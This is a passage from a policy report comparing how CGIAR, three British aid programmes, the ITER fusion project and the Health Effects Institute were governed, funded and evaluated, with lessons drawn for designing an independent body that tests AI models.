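Three of the 15 centres were not part of the 2023 agreement. ICRISAT, which works on crops for dry tropical regions, signed later, according to the food trade publication Nuffoods Spectrum. The other two, the forestry centres CIFOR and ICRAF, had already merged their operations and built a joint programme on trees and landscapes, with support from their host countries, Indonesia and Kenya. In a joint statement with them, CGIAR (2024) promised closer cooperation and new fundraising. In June 2026 the council was still urging the pair, now called the Landscape Alliance, to take its seat on the central board. The board that CGIAR announced that month had 12 centre chairs rather than 13.

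There are good arguments for letting centres keep this freedom. Host countries appoint some members of centre boards, and those members would have had little influence if a common group had held two thirds of the votes. A centre's trustees also remain legally responsible if it runs out of money, so it is risky for them to hand decisions to people who do not share that responsibility. And a centre with many funders can survive losing one, as CIMMYT says of its own diverse partnerships.

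The World Bank's evaluation recognised that newer research topics were closer to the farmer and needed local expertise, but it proposed that national research institutes take over some of that work. That would favour a smaller role for the international centres, which weakens local knowledge as an argument for them. Autonomy also causes problems when money is short, because each centre has reason to protect its own programme even if another centre could do the work better.

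CGIAR is a partial exception to Provan and Kenis's prediction that networks rarely turn back from centralisation. It kept a separate central organisation, but after an attempt to govern the members through common trustees, they regained control of most votes on its board. In a letter with the 2026 amendments, CGIAR (2026) left the new board several questions, including how the board's accountability relates to the council's and whether to refine the board model again. According to CGIAR, Hailemariam Dessalegn, a former prime minister of Ethiopia, has chaired the board since August 2026. It is too early to know whether the centres will accept painful decisions more readily now that their chairs help make them.

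### Scientific advice and impact assessment

CGIAR relies on bodies outside its centres and central office to judge its research. The Independent Science for Development Council advises on scientific strategy. The Standing Panel on Impact Assessment advises on how to measure what the research achieves for people. The Independent Advisory and Evaluation Service supports both and carries out a multi-year programme of evaluations.

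The funders' council appoints the members of both panels, who answer to it. It also approves the evaluation plan and the three bodies' budget. The central board can comment on the plan but can't veto it, and a representative of the science council attends board meetings without a vote. The funders' council's control matters more now that centre chairs hold most of the board's votes, because without it the centres would supervise the people who assess them.

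The arrangement protects the assessors from the centres better than it protects them from the funders. Funders also have a stake in good results, because they must justify their spending at home. At the December 2025 meeting, council members praised the bodies' evidence but asked for "succinct results and stories that they can present to their Ministers, without caveats". The request was about presentation, and there is no sign that anyone tried to change a finding. But the people who made it also approve the assessors' budget and appointments. If AI developers sat on an equivalent council, they would have the same power over the people who judge their products.

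## Aid programmes run by a prime contractor, a hired manager or the partners themselves

CGIAR's central office had to lead centres that could largely do without it because they had their own donors. Aid programmes, by contrast, usually start with a government that has money for a fixed number of years and must decide who will manage it. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which ran most of the country's foreign aid until 2020, paid wholly or partly for three programmes that were managed in different ways. In CARIAA, a climate research programme, groups of institutions managed the work themselves. For BRACED, which helped communities cope with climate extremes, and for the Girls' Education Challenge, DFID hired outside firms to manage the grants. The three programmes are easier to compare because they shared a funder, although they differed in size and subject.

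### CARIAA: leaders who did not control the money

The Collaborative Adaptation Research Initiative in Africa and Asia was a seven-year programme worth 70 million Canadian dollars (CAD), according to Technology Times' *IDRC UK research consortia to tackle adaptation issues* (2014). Through it, DFID and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded four consortia to study how people adapt to climate change. ASSAR and PRISE worked in dry regions, DECCMA in river deltas, and HI-AWARE in river basins fed by Himalayan glaciers. *Building climate resilience in Africa & Asia* (Currie-Alder, Cundill Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail how the consortia were run. Its writers were IDRC staff and people who had worked in the consortia, and it had no external review, but they are frank about what went wrong.

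Each consortium had four or five core partners and between four and 20 others. IDRC required it to name a lead organisation, which supplied a principal investigator and a coordinator. The principal investigator chaired a committee with a representative from each of the other core partners. But IDRC signed a separate grant agreement with each core partner and paid it directly, and IDRC officers authorised the payments. The principal investigator was therefore accountable for the whole consortium's research but could not withhold money from a partner that missed a deadline.

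Currie-Alder and colleagues report that principal investigators had few ways to deal with partners that did not deliver, and that some partners at first treated their grant as a budget for their own activities. Cundill, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Large‐Scale Transdisciplinary Collaboration for Adaptation Research*, add that the separate agreements discouraged collaboration because each partner reported to the funder individually. Some consortia responded by signing a further agreement that made the partners accountable to each other. One consortium with a dominant lead hired an independent broker to help all the partners write rules for working together, which they later used to settle disagreements. Cundill and colleagues say this took a lot of time and effort but was worth it.

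As the programme neared its final year, IDRC helped the consortium leaders compare spending across the group, and each consortium then moved funds from partners that were underspending to others. Currie-Alder and colleagues conclude that IDRC could have required principal investigators from the start to approve each stage payment and to reassign funds when necessary. They also think leaders needed prompt access to information on every partner's financial and technical progress.

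IDRC did not give each lead organisation the whole budget because a single grant might have narrowed the field of applicants and would have moved the work of managing it from IDRC to the researchers. Few organisations can receive and account for such large sums or easily transfer money to partners in other countries. The lead organisations of PRISE and HI-AWARE could have passed money on, but the universities that led ASSAR and DECCMA would have found it harder.

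The consortia took more than a year to set up. The funders presented CARIAA on 2 December 2012, before inviting applications, and the research programme started about 15 months later, on 7 March 2014, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute (IISD 2012, 2014). Even then, members of ASSAR, most of whom had never worked together, found it hard to discuss budgets and deadlines until they trusted each other more. DECCMA lost its planned site in the Nile delta when a North African partner decided not to take part, and PRISE lost a core partner in East Africa over the quality of its research. Both had to reorganise their work and budgets because the programme made it difficult to change core partners.

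### What coordination cost in CARIAA

Nobody measured how many hours the consortia spent on coordination, but the budget gives a partial picture. CARIAA allocated 78% of its money directly to the consortia and 9% to work that connected them. The remaining 13%, about CAD 9 million, was for everything else, including programme management. Cundill and colleagues say IDRC spent about half of the programme management budget on designing and leading the collaboration.

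The consortia also spent money and time on coordination. HI-AWARE set aside 30% of its budget for shared expenses such as travel and meetings. Each consortium received over CAD 13 million, so this came to roughly CAD 4 million, though some of it would have been necessary under any arrangement. Principal investigators also worked many more hours than the budget covered. Currie-Alder and colleagues acknowledge that the consortia saved the funders coordination work largely by passing it to the researchers, and that the workload pushed some researchers towards exhaustion. A funder that looked only at its own administration would have underestimated the money and work the model required.

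Reporting added to the workload. For most of the programme, each core partner sent IDRC its own financial and technical reports, and the lead organisation also reported on the consortium as a whole, so a consortium with five core partners had to prepare six sets of reports. At the end, IDRC asked each consortium for a single final report instead.

DECCMA had the most organisations and found coordination particularly difficult. Currie-Alder and colleagues suggest keeping committees to 12 people or fewer and giving each level of the programme no more than about six units to oversee. This is a rule of thumb from one programme, but it is close to Provan and Kenis's limit for shared governance.

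Choosing research methods was also difficult. One ASSAR participant said the hardest part of working in a consortium was agreeing on methods, which the group still hadn't done, and complained that it fell back on familiar tools such as household surveys. Most of the consortia allowed some variation between regions or projects, which avoided long arguments but made the results harder to compare. DECCMA used the most uniform approach, perhaps because it had grown out of an earlier project and some members already knew how the others worked. A group meant to align data management across all four consortia started after they had built their datasets, too late to be of much use.

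At the programme's last annual review, participants wanted future programmes to have a stronger body to coordinate themes across the consortia. They also wanted flexible work plans, prompt payment and freedom for members to join and leave. Currie-Alder and colleagues add that a principal investigator should spend at least a third of her time on the consortium, and that the coordinator should have a bigger budget or a more senior position. IDRC had planned the coordinator's job as an administrative role, but the coordinators acted as deputies to busy professors and directors.

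Despite the participants' complaints, 88% of respondents to ASSAR's 2018 survey said the consortium was important or extremely important to their work, up from 80% in 2016. People who had given up on it may have been less likely to answer. Lafontaine, Volonté and colleagues (2018) evaluated the whole programme in *Collaborative adaptation research initiative in Africa and Asia*. They rated its research "very good" overall and credited it with contributing to more than 20 local or national plans and to policies in 11 countries.

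An earlier IDRC and DFID programme supported 41 separate projects on climate adaptation in Africa between 2006 and 2012. These projects had produced 48 peer-reviewed texts by the time of their final evaluation, while Lafontaine and colleagues counted 62 peer-reviewed papers from CARIAA. The comparison is rough because the two programmes had different aims, and paper counts don't show whether working as a consortium made the research better.

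### Prime contractors and the organisations below them

If IDRC had given each lead organisation the whole budget, the lead would have become a prime contractor. USAID, the US government's aid agency until it closed in 2025, often hired a prime contractor, whose subcontractors included organisations in the country receiving aid. This gave USAID fewer contracts to manage, and the prime contractor could stop paying an organisation that failed to deliver, which CARIAA's principal investigators could not do.

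The extra layer costs money. Suppose a payer provides $5 million for work by a local subcontractor. If the prime contractor keeps 10% ($500,000) for managing the subcontractor, which then spends 20% of what it receives ($900,000) on its own overheads, $3.6 million is left for the work itself. A direct contract would save the $500,000, but the payer would then need its own staff to choose and supervise the subcontractor. These rates are invented, and real ones depend on the contract and on what each organisation counts as overhead.

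The same example shows why the share of aid that reaches local organisations depends on how one counts it. The subcontractor received $4.5 million, but the payer's records would show no direct payment to a local organisation. Counting only direct payments understates how much local organisations receive, but including subcontracts hides the fact that someone else decides what they do with the money.

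A prime contractor can also pass financial risk to its subcontractors. Under a fixed price, the subcontractor pays for any overrun. If the prime contractor pays only after the government has accepted the work, a small organisation may have to cover months of salaries while it waits. This can hurt the prime contractor too, because a subcontractor that runs out of money cannot finish its part. ASSAR had to change its activities and budget midway through when one of its smaller partners went bankrupt, though Currie-Alder and colleagues don't say what caused the bankruptcy.

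In CARIAA, the core partners hired most of the other organisations as subcontractors. The subcontractors had narrower tasks, depended on the core partners for money and had to report to them, but did not necessarily have a say in managing the consortium. One ASSAR participant thought that opportunities sometimes favoured the lead partners, perhaps because of the contracts. Cundill and colleagues warn that a highly ranked university may resent working as a subcontractor to a lower-ranked one. A testing body might face the same problem if a well-known laboratory had to work for a small evaluator.

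### The Girls' Education Challenge: a hired manager in a hurry

DFID launched the Girls' Education Challenge in 2011 with £355 million and a target of reaching one million marginalised girls. It hired a group led by the accountancy firm PwC to manage the fund and another led by the consultancy Coffey to evaluate the programme. The grants came through three funding windows: a large one for expanding existing approaches, one for innovation and one for partnerships with companies.

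In *GEC Process Review Report*, Griffiths, Craft and colleagues (2016) examined how the programme had started and concluded that central management through a fund manager was more effective than the alternatives. DFID lacked the staff, flexibility and expertise to run such a large programme itself. The fund manager gave every applicant the same process for finance, monitoring and payment, so a small team at DFID could concentrate on the programme's overall direction.

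Coffey wrote the review and had been involved since the early stages, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The reviewers recognised this and required at least three sources for each main finding. They interviewed people from 20 of the 37 projects, three from DFID, two from Coffey and eight from the fund manager. The fund manager had an obvious interest in the finding about central management. No other organisation ran a similar set of projects without a fund manager, so the finding is a judgement about what DFID could have managed on its own.

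The review's evidence on timing is stronger. DFID hired the fund manager less than two weeks before opening the first and largest window. It had also decided to pay many projects partly by results, meaning improvements in girls' learning, but nobody had time to settle how to define or measure those improvements before organisations applied. Applicants were confused, and DFID and its two managers spent the following months catching up. DFID had approved the programme in September 2011, but projects in the first window did not finish their initial measurements until March 2014. Those in the partnerships window took another year.

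The innovation window worked better in one respect because DFID and the fund manager added a preparatory phase, in which projects developed their designs before receiving a full contract. This gave the fund manager some leverage, whereas some projects in the first window, which already had contracts for the whole period, resisted changing their designs when initial measurements suggested they should. Griffiths and colleagues recommend a preparatory phase for every project, and one for the managers before they invite applications.

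The manager was also remote from the projects at first, with neither the time nor the budget to support them in each country, and DFID had not given its own country offices a formal role. Some project teams learned only later that their work overlapped with other DFID work nearby. The fund manager eventually appointed monitors in each country, which helped. A central manager can therefore bring consistency but miss things a local partner would have noticed.

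The government's public promise to reach a million girls caused a different problem. The fund manager considered the cost per girl when choosing projects. This favoured projects with many participants over those for disabled girls or girls who had never been to school, who cost more to reach. Some expensive projects were still approved, but the fund manager's staff kept a running total to make sure the whole programme reached a million. The programme helped many marginalised girls, but it did not consistently meet its aim of reaching the most marginalised. DFID's contract documents show that it created a separate funding window in the second phase for up to 500,000 highly marginalised girls who had dropped out of school or never attended.

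Paying by results gave the projects a common aim and made DFID insist on careful measurement, but projects in the innovation window said it discouraged them from trying new ideas. The fund manager recommended exempting projects in fragile countries after they raised ethical and safety concerns, for example about comparing girls who received help with girls who didn't. The projects had no vote on the rules but could persuade the manager to change them.

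New organisations found it hard to get through the innovation window's selection process. Among the applicants selected at the first stage, 61% had not received DFID money before, but only five of the 19 lead organisations in the final group were new to DFID. The review does not show that the application process alone caused this, but applicants had to meet demanding measurement requirements, and many projects were less able to do so than DFID had expected.

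### Who evaluated the projects

The Girls' Education Challenge separated the organisation that managed the grants from the one that evaluated the programme, but much of the evidence still came from the projects. DFID's *Management Response & Recommendations Action Plan* explains that each project in the first phase carried out its own impact evaluation, and that Coffey, the evaluation manager, then analysed these together. Coffey collected its own data only for the largest funding window. Under the terms of its contract, it would recommend projects for detailed evaluation, but DFID and the programme's board would choose them.

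There is some good evidence that the second phase got results. Tetra Tech (2024), which evaluated that phase, studied three of the 14 projects for the most marginalised girls and found that in Ethiopia and Nepal the benefits it could measure were worth 4.0 to 5.4 times the costs. This is better evidence about the projects than about the fund manager, since nobody knows how the projects would have done under another arrangement.

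BRACED, by contrast, divided its management between a fund manager and a knowledge manager, and DFID's *Terms of Reference for the Knowledge Manager and Fund Managers* (2018) sets separate terms for each role. The programme ran for three years with £110 million, according to BRACED's *Evaluating complex programmes* (2017). KPMG, another accountancy firm, managed the funds, according to a study of the programme's emergency funding by ODI, a British development think tank. The knowledge manager was responsible for learning and for planning the programme's evaluation.

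This kept KPMG from evaluating the grants it managed, but the knowledge manager had several audiences to satisfy. In its evaluation plan, BRACED (2020) describes trying to combine the demands of DFID, the World Bank, the fund manager and the organisations carrying out the projects. Like the Girls' Education Challenge, BRACED relied on evidence from the projects. Its final evaluation, *Resilience results*, brings together separate evaluations of each project and uses evidence from the organisations running them. That is a reasonable way to learn which approaches seem to work, but if a project measured the wrong thing, the central team couldn't easily fill the gap.

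The programme also did not fully separate monitoring from evaluation. Silva Villanueva, who had helped to monitor change in BRACED (Silva Villanueva and Gould, 2023), also contributed to the evaluation of the programme's extension and reviewed the report. Her knowledge of the programme was probably useful, but it came from working on the monitoring. The report (Hepworth et al., 2020) took account of comments from the projects and the fund manager and recorded disagreements where relevant, so readers can see when the people under evaluation disputed a conclusion.

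BRACED also had trouble with timing. At a workshop in January 2014, organisations were preparing full applications and asking about monitoring requirements while DFID (2014) was still inviting bids for the role of knowledge manager. As with the Girls' Education Challenge, projects had to plan their measurements before the body that would bring the results together was in place.

### How the arrangements compare

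The table covers the three British programmes. It leaves out prime contracting, because none of them used a prime contractor for the whole programme.

| | CARIAA | BRACED | Girls' Education Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who managed the work | Partners, under a lead with little control over money | A fund manager and a knowledge manager | A fund manager and an evaluation manager |
| Start-up time | 15 months from announcement to launch | No like-for-like figure | 30 months from approval to the end of the first window's initial measurements |
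| Management cost | Up to 13% of the budget outside the consortia, plus unmeasured work inside them | No like-for-like figure | No like-for-like figure |
| Accountability for the work | Each core partner answered to IDRC | Projects and both managers under DFID's programme | Projects answered to the fund manager, which answered to DFID |
| Partners' influence | Core partners sat on the committee; subcontractors often did not | Projects could comment on the evaluation of the extension | Projects could ask the fund manager to change rules |

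The start-up times aren't comparable, because CARIAA's ends when research began, whereas the figure for the Girls' Education Challenge includes choosing projects and surveying girls. They therefore don't show that a hired manager is slower. The cost figures are also a poor basis for ranking the arrangements. A fair comparison would have to count the unpaid time partners spend on work such as chasing late reports, as well as the fund manager's fee.

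The programmes suggest what problems each arrangement is likely to have. CARIAA gave the core partners real influence, but when one of them failed to deliver, the person responsible for the result had little power to respond. The Girls' Education Challenge had a manager with that power over some of its projects, but DFID hired the manager too late for it to prepare. A prime contractor would have had power over its subcontractors, but it would have added another layer of management and left the organisations at the bottom with less influence. Some of these problems come from the timetable or the contract rather than the arrangement itself. DFID could have hired the fund manager six months earlier, and IDRC could have let principal investigators approve payments without giving up its separate grants.

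### Which findings apply to testing

Aid programmes deliver research or services, while a testing body judges products. This difference matters most for independence, because the programmes offer little evidence on how a manager would behave when judging the organisations that pay it. DFID had an interest in showing that its money worked, but it had no product whose sale depended on the manager's findings.

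The finding about control over money does apply here, because testers who share a secure environment depend on each other's deadlines. But letting the lead approve payments is riskier in testing than it was in climate research, because she could withhold the fee by calling a report inadequate when she disliked its conclusion. The contract could instead tie payment to completing the written test plan and refer disputes about quality to an outside panel like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose.

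Payment by results does not transfer to AI safety testing, because a test has no desired result. An education programme can sensibly pay for better scores because it wants girls to learn more. Evaluators who earned more for every dangerous ability they found would have a reason to raise false alarms, and those who earned more when a model passed would have a reason to go easy on it. Volume targets are tempting, as they were in girls' education, because they are simple to announce. But a body that promised to test 50 models a year at a low cost per model would be drawn towards short automated tests and away from months of work on a single serious risk.

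Arguments over method matter more in testing than they did in CARIAA. Farming studies in Ghana and Bangladesh can use different questions and still be useful in both places, but rival companies' models can be compared only if they are tested by a common method. Someone therefore has to be able to settle that method before the tests start. This need not be a permanent director, since DECCMA managed a common approach through its partners, but a new group of competitors would not have DECCMA's history of working together.

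CARIAA's openness would be harder for a testing body to copy. Its participants shared files across all four consortia, and they wanted members to be able to join and leave more easily. A testing body has to keep its questions and the models secure. Each new member would therefore need security checks as well as access to the systems, and members who left would still know something about the tests.

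AI developers test their own models, and an outside body could collect and compare their results, much as the central evaluators of DFID's programmes did with the projects' own reports. It could correct errors in the analysis and notice when two companies had measured different things. It could not find an ability that no developer had looked for, or tell whether a company had left out an awkward result. For that it would need the money and access to run its own tests, as Coffey had when it collected its own data for the first window of the Girls' Education Challenge.

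## ITER: an international project before and after its director gained authority

CARIAA's principal investigators were responsible for their partners' work but could not withhold the partners' money. The director of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In 2015 the project's members promised a new director, Bernard Bigot, more authority. ITER therefore allows a comparison that most collaborations don't, because the same members ran the project first under a director with little authority and then under one with more.

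Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. ITER's designers want it to fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, and produce ten times as much power as it takes to start the reaction. The reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets that keep the hot fuel away from the walls. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed an agreement in 2006 to build it together.

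### Seven members, seven purchasing agencies

The European Union, as host, bears 45.5% of the cost and each of the other six members bears just over 9%, according to *Pull together for fusion*, an article Bigot wrote soon after becoming director-general. Members contribute most of this as components instead of cash. Each member has a purchasing office, called a domestic agency, which hires companies to make that member's share of the parts. The central ITER Organization specifies the design, manages the overall schedule and assembles the reactor, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A director-general runs the organization, and a council of officials from the seven members governs it.

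The members chose this arrangement because they wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, which could become a lucrative industry. Science (2014) reported that six nations were making superconducting cable for the magnets. The vacuum vessel is a steel chamber made in nine sectors. When Bigot wrote, Europe was responsible for seven and South Korea for two. The manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances and had to duplicate work such as building mock-ups. A change to one part affected others, and Bigot put the cost of the resulting back-and-forth at tens of millions of euros. The ITER Organization had to fit the sectors together, but the manufacturers' contracts were with the agencies.

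The agencies also held the money. Iotti, who then chaired the council, told a US congressional committee that the director-general had no direct control over the agencies (*Testimony (Written Statement) of Robert C. Iotti*, 2014). He described a frequent dispute in which the central organisation considered a design change essential but the agency responsible couldn't afford it. Decisions about cost or schedule required unanimity, or at least the members' best efforts to reach consensus, so the member whose agency couldn't pay could block the change.

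Suppose a change costs one agency €10 million and saves the other members €30 million during assembly. The project gains €20 million, but the agency that pays has a reason to refuse.

National budgets made this worse. The United States kept its yearly funding low until the project had a reliable schedule, but this delayed American components, which made the schedule less reliable. GAO found that the US Department of Energy could not commit to a cost or completion date, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

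### The 2013 management assessment

The ITER agreement requires a management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the third with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). The council, whose members the report criticized, let only a small number of senior managers and council members read it. Iotti told *Science* that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might otherwise have taken the project for a major failure. The summary soon leaked.

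The assessors warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They said the leadership was weak and lacked urgency. Science reported their finding that the council acted only on unanimous decisions, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. They also found that ITER had too many senior managers, partly because staff nationalities had to reflect each member's share of the funding. Agencies in conflict with the central organisation sometimes went to their delegates on the council without its knowledge.

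The assessors made 11 recommendations, including appointing a new director-general sooner than planned, having fewer senior managers, setting a realistic schedule and strengthening systems engineering, which is the work of making sure that separately built parts function together. They also urged the council to act like a company's board of directors. ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014) records that the council unanimously approved reforms in response to all the recommendations. The council did not try to change the treaty, a step Iotti considered virtually impossible.

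By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. The estimate for the American share had risen from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013.

It is less clear whether Osamu Motojima, the director-general from 2010 to 2015, lacked authority or failed to use it. In December 2013 he asked the council for "more authority and flexibility" (Motojima 2013). He also complained that nationality sometimes prevented him from appointing the most qualified people. Iotti replied that Motojima had been free to appoint them, but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

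### What Bigot asked for

Bigot took the job on condition that the director-general would have "full authority over the whole project". He set up an executive project board, where the heads of the agencies and the central managers met at least once a month to settle disputes. Joint teams of 20 to 50 people from the central organisation and the agencies dealt with technical problems, including how to assemble the vacuum vessel. The reforms listed in Bigot (2015) also included finalising the design of critical components, which would leave fewer changes to argue about.

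He also asked for a reserve fund, to which the agencies would contribute in proportion to their members' shares. In the example above, the director could pay the €10 million from the fund, and the agency would no longer have a reason to refuse. Bigot thought the fund should equal about 20% of fabrication costs, or €600 million on the €3 billion of manufacturing contracts then under way. In June 2015 the council took note of the new board and discussed setting up the fund (ITER Organization, 2015).

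The agencies remained legally separate, so the director's new authority rested largely on the members' willingness to support him. In an earlier version of the joint board, which Iotti described in 2014, the director-general would announce decisions that the agencies had already agreed to. The board helped the agencies agree faster, and Bigot had a stronger mandate than Motojima, but neither the board nor Bigot could force a member to pay for something it opposed.

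### Schedules before and after

In May 2016 Bigot called the earlier dates "totally unrealistic", as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and gave 2025 as the date for first plasma, the machine's first brief test. Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016) put the total cost at $22 billion. The dates for the 2024 schedule come from a Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The extra cost comes from a Turkish news report, Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*.

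| Year of estimate | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | About $5 billion |
| 2014 | 2020 | 2027 | At least €16 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | $22 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

The planned date of first operation slipped by nine years between 2006 and 2016 and by another nine between 2016 and 2024, so the reforms made no visible difference to it. But the 2034 date is for the start of a research programme with hydrogen and deuterium, which is more demanding than the first plasma once planned for 2025, so the date of deuterium-tritium operation is a fairer comparison. That date slipped by eight years between the 2014 and 2016 estimates, largely because the new schedule accounted for delays that had built up before Bigot arrived, and by four years after that.

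Outside reviewers saw an improvement at first. In 2016, an independent panel backed the new schedule but balked at the cost (Clery, 2016, *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost*). Bigot (2017) quoted independent experts who found "substantial improvement in project performance", though he chose the quotations himself. In the Department of Energy's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016), the US energy secretary supported staying in the project on condition that progress continued and the council agreed to further reforms.

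Some of the improvement began before Bigot. Iotti testified that ITER met only about half of its milestones before it introduced an annual work plan for 2014, and then met nearly all of them for five months. Easier milestones could explain part of that. The European agency, the largest, also changed its leadership at almost the same time as the central organisation. Pietro Barabaschi became its acting director in March 2015 and drew up his own reform plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. A better working relationship after 2015 could therefore owe as much to him as to Bigot's new powers.

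Barabaschi has led ITER itself since 2022, and assembly has recently gone well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of nine large reactor modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in November. Both dates are ahead of the 2024 schedule, but that schedule gave the builders much more time than the one it replaced.

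### Late authority or hard engineering?

Bigot's explanation was that the director's authority had come late. In 2015 he wrote that it was already too late and too costly to change how the members were making the vacuum vessel, and that an earlier joint team would have saved time and money. Manufacturing times support his explanation. The last European sector arrived in October 2026 after 16 years of manufacturing, so work on it began about five years before he became director.

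But the project had serious technical problems that no voting rule would have prevented. In late 2021, leak tests revealed cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which lies between the vacuum vessel and the very cold magnets. Sözcü attributes the cracks to stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver-plating. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out an installed module. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023) reported that repairs could take up to two years, with part of the work done alongside other assembly. The pandemic had already caused stoppages and shutdowns, which Bigot described in the 2019 financial report (ITER Organization, 2020).

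These setbacks don't account for the whole delay, since the project was years late before anyone found the defects. Engineering problems are also hard to separate from management problems. In GAO's account, the largest addition to the American cost estimate after 2008 was about $770 million, which reflected a better understanding of what the hardware would cost. Delays added about $544 million. An incomplete design is a technical problem, but starting to order parts before finishing the design is a management decision, and Iotti counted it as one. He also pointed out that unprecedented nuclear projects run by the United States alone had gone over budget and schedule, so projects this new can overrun even without disputes between members.

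Some critics thought management remained poor even after the reforms. Claessens (2022), an opponent of the management, alleged serious mismanagement inside the ITER Organization and linked it to concerns raised by the French nuclear regulator. The allegation is not conclusive, but giving a director more authority can also speed up bad decisions.

The reforms probably helped ITER settle disputes between agencies. The evidence that they sped up the reactor's construction is weak, because nobody can know how late the reactor would have been without them, and the pandemic and the defects came before the reforms had been in place for ten years. A body that tests AI models works in weeks or months, so its leader could affect results much sooner than Bigot could affect components that take 16 years to make.

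### What in-kind contributions do to a leader's control

When members contribute cash, a director can stop paying one supplier and hire another. If a member owes her a magnet instead, she can press for it or ask the council to intervene, but she has no money of her own to buy a replacement. Even CGIAR's executive, who controls little of the centres' income, has a common fund to direct. Barabaschi told The Economist that no single member's contribution to ITER was indispensable but that replacing a supplier could cause significant delays, according to *Cel mai mare reactor termonuclear din Europa se folosește de expertiză rusească*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Libertatea.

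Contributions in kind also hide costs. ITER credits members for their components in its own unit of account, while each member calculates their cost in its own currency. A director can therefore know that a member has met 60% of its obligation without knowing whether the member can afford the other 40%.

On the other hand, ITER might not have had seven members if they had all had to pay in cash. About 80% of the American contribution consists of parts made in the United States, which supports jobs there and gives Congress a reason to keep paying. The agreement allows any member except the European Union to withdraw after ten years, but a member that leaves still owes all its components and cash for the construction phase. This removes most of what it could save by free-riding.

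An AI testing body that relied on lent staff, computing and model access would probably face similar limits. If its members split their contributions between cash and in-kind support as the United States does for ITER, a body with a $30 million budget would receive $24 million in kind and at most $6 million in cash. A lent engineer would take instructions from the body's director, but her employer would still decide whether to promote her and could recall her. Free computing from one developer might be useless for testing a rival's model, because the rival may refuse to put its model on those machines.

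A reserve fund would solve much of this, since a testing body's director could use it to hire engineers and rent computing from a neutral provider. It would not buy access to an unreleased model, though. ITER moved production of some vacuum vessel sectors from Europe to South Korea, which eventually made four of the nine, but a testing body can get a company's unreleased model only from that company.

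Developers may also have less reason to deliver on time than ITER's members, who delay a reactor they want when they are late. By delivering late, a developer may avoid bad publicity until its product is on sale. Founders would therefore need to put the delivery date and the length of access in the written test plan, and let the director announce when a developer misses the date.

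## Two bodies funded half by governments and half by the sector they examine

All seven members of ITER gain if the reactor works, but a body that examines its funders' activities is in a harder position because a correct finding may cost them money. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) funds research on how air pollution affects people, and companies that make vehicles and engines are supposed to provide half of its core funding. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules against doping in sport and checks that others enforce them, and the Olympic movement pays half of its costs. Governments are supposed to pay the other half in both cases. WADA's funders hold most of the seats on its board. HEI's funders help choose its directors but have no vote after that.

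### HEI's board and its two committees

A 1977 change to the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022) recalls that the industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly and that the result was "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided there must be a better way to produce research both could trust, and the Health Effects Institute (HEI) opened in 1980. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is the institute's own account.

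The EPA says it provides half of HEI's core funds. The core industry money comes from vehicle and engine makers. GAO's 1986 review, *Air Quality Standards*, counted 24 of them, and there were 19 in 2025. HEI was slow to produce results. At the time of GAO's review, it had completed only four projects and had 49 under way.

The EPA's administrator and the core industry sponsors must agree on the members of HEI's board, so either side can block a director it considers biased, but neither can fill the board with its own people. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

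HEI's Research Committee invites proposals, chooses between them and oversees the work. The 11 members listed in HEI's *Annual Report 2025* all worked at universities. According to the description of the latest EPA grant on HigherGov, a database of US government awards, outside experts assess the proposals first, and the board gives final approval after examining how the committee made its choice. The Review Committee, which takes no part in choosing or overseeing studies, examines the finished report and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. HEI separates the two roles because people who have chosen a study and supervised it for years have a reason to think it went well.

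HEI publishes every result, positive or negative, together with the Review Committee's commentary. Researchers may also publish in scientific journals, but they must give HEI a full report of all the analyses they ran. Otherwise, a researcher who ran ten analyses could publish only the two most striking. HEI also has access to all the underlying data when it reviews a study.

HEI takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared people would otherwise read later findings as support for positions HEI had already taken. An AI testing body could do the same by reporting how often a model completed a hacking task without recommending whether to release the model. That would be harder than it sounds, since many of those paying for the test would want a recommendation.

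Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) do have a say in the five-year plan that sets its research priorities. They can't suppress a result, but they can steer the institute away from a question that might produce an unwelcome one. HEI also thanks employees of ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, all of which fund HEI, among the 2025 peer reviewers for its separate energy programme. Peer reviewers give advice and cannot block a report, but this still involves sponsors more closely than Greenbaum's statement that they have no involvement in review suggests.

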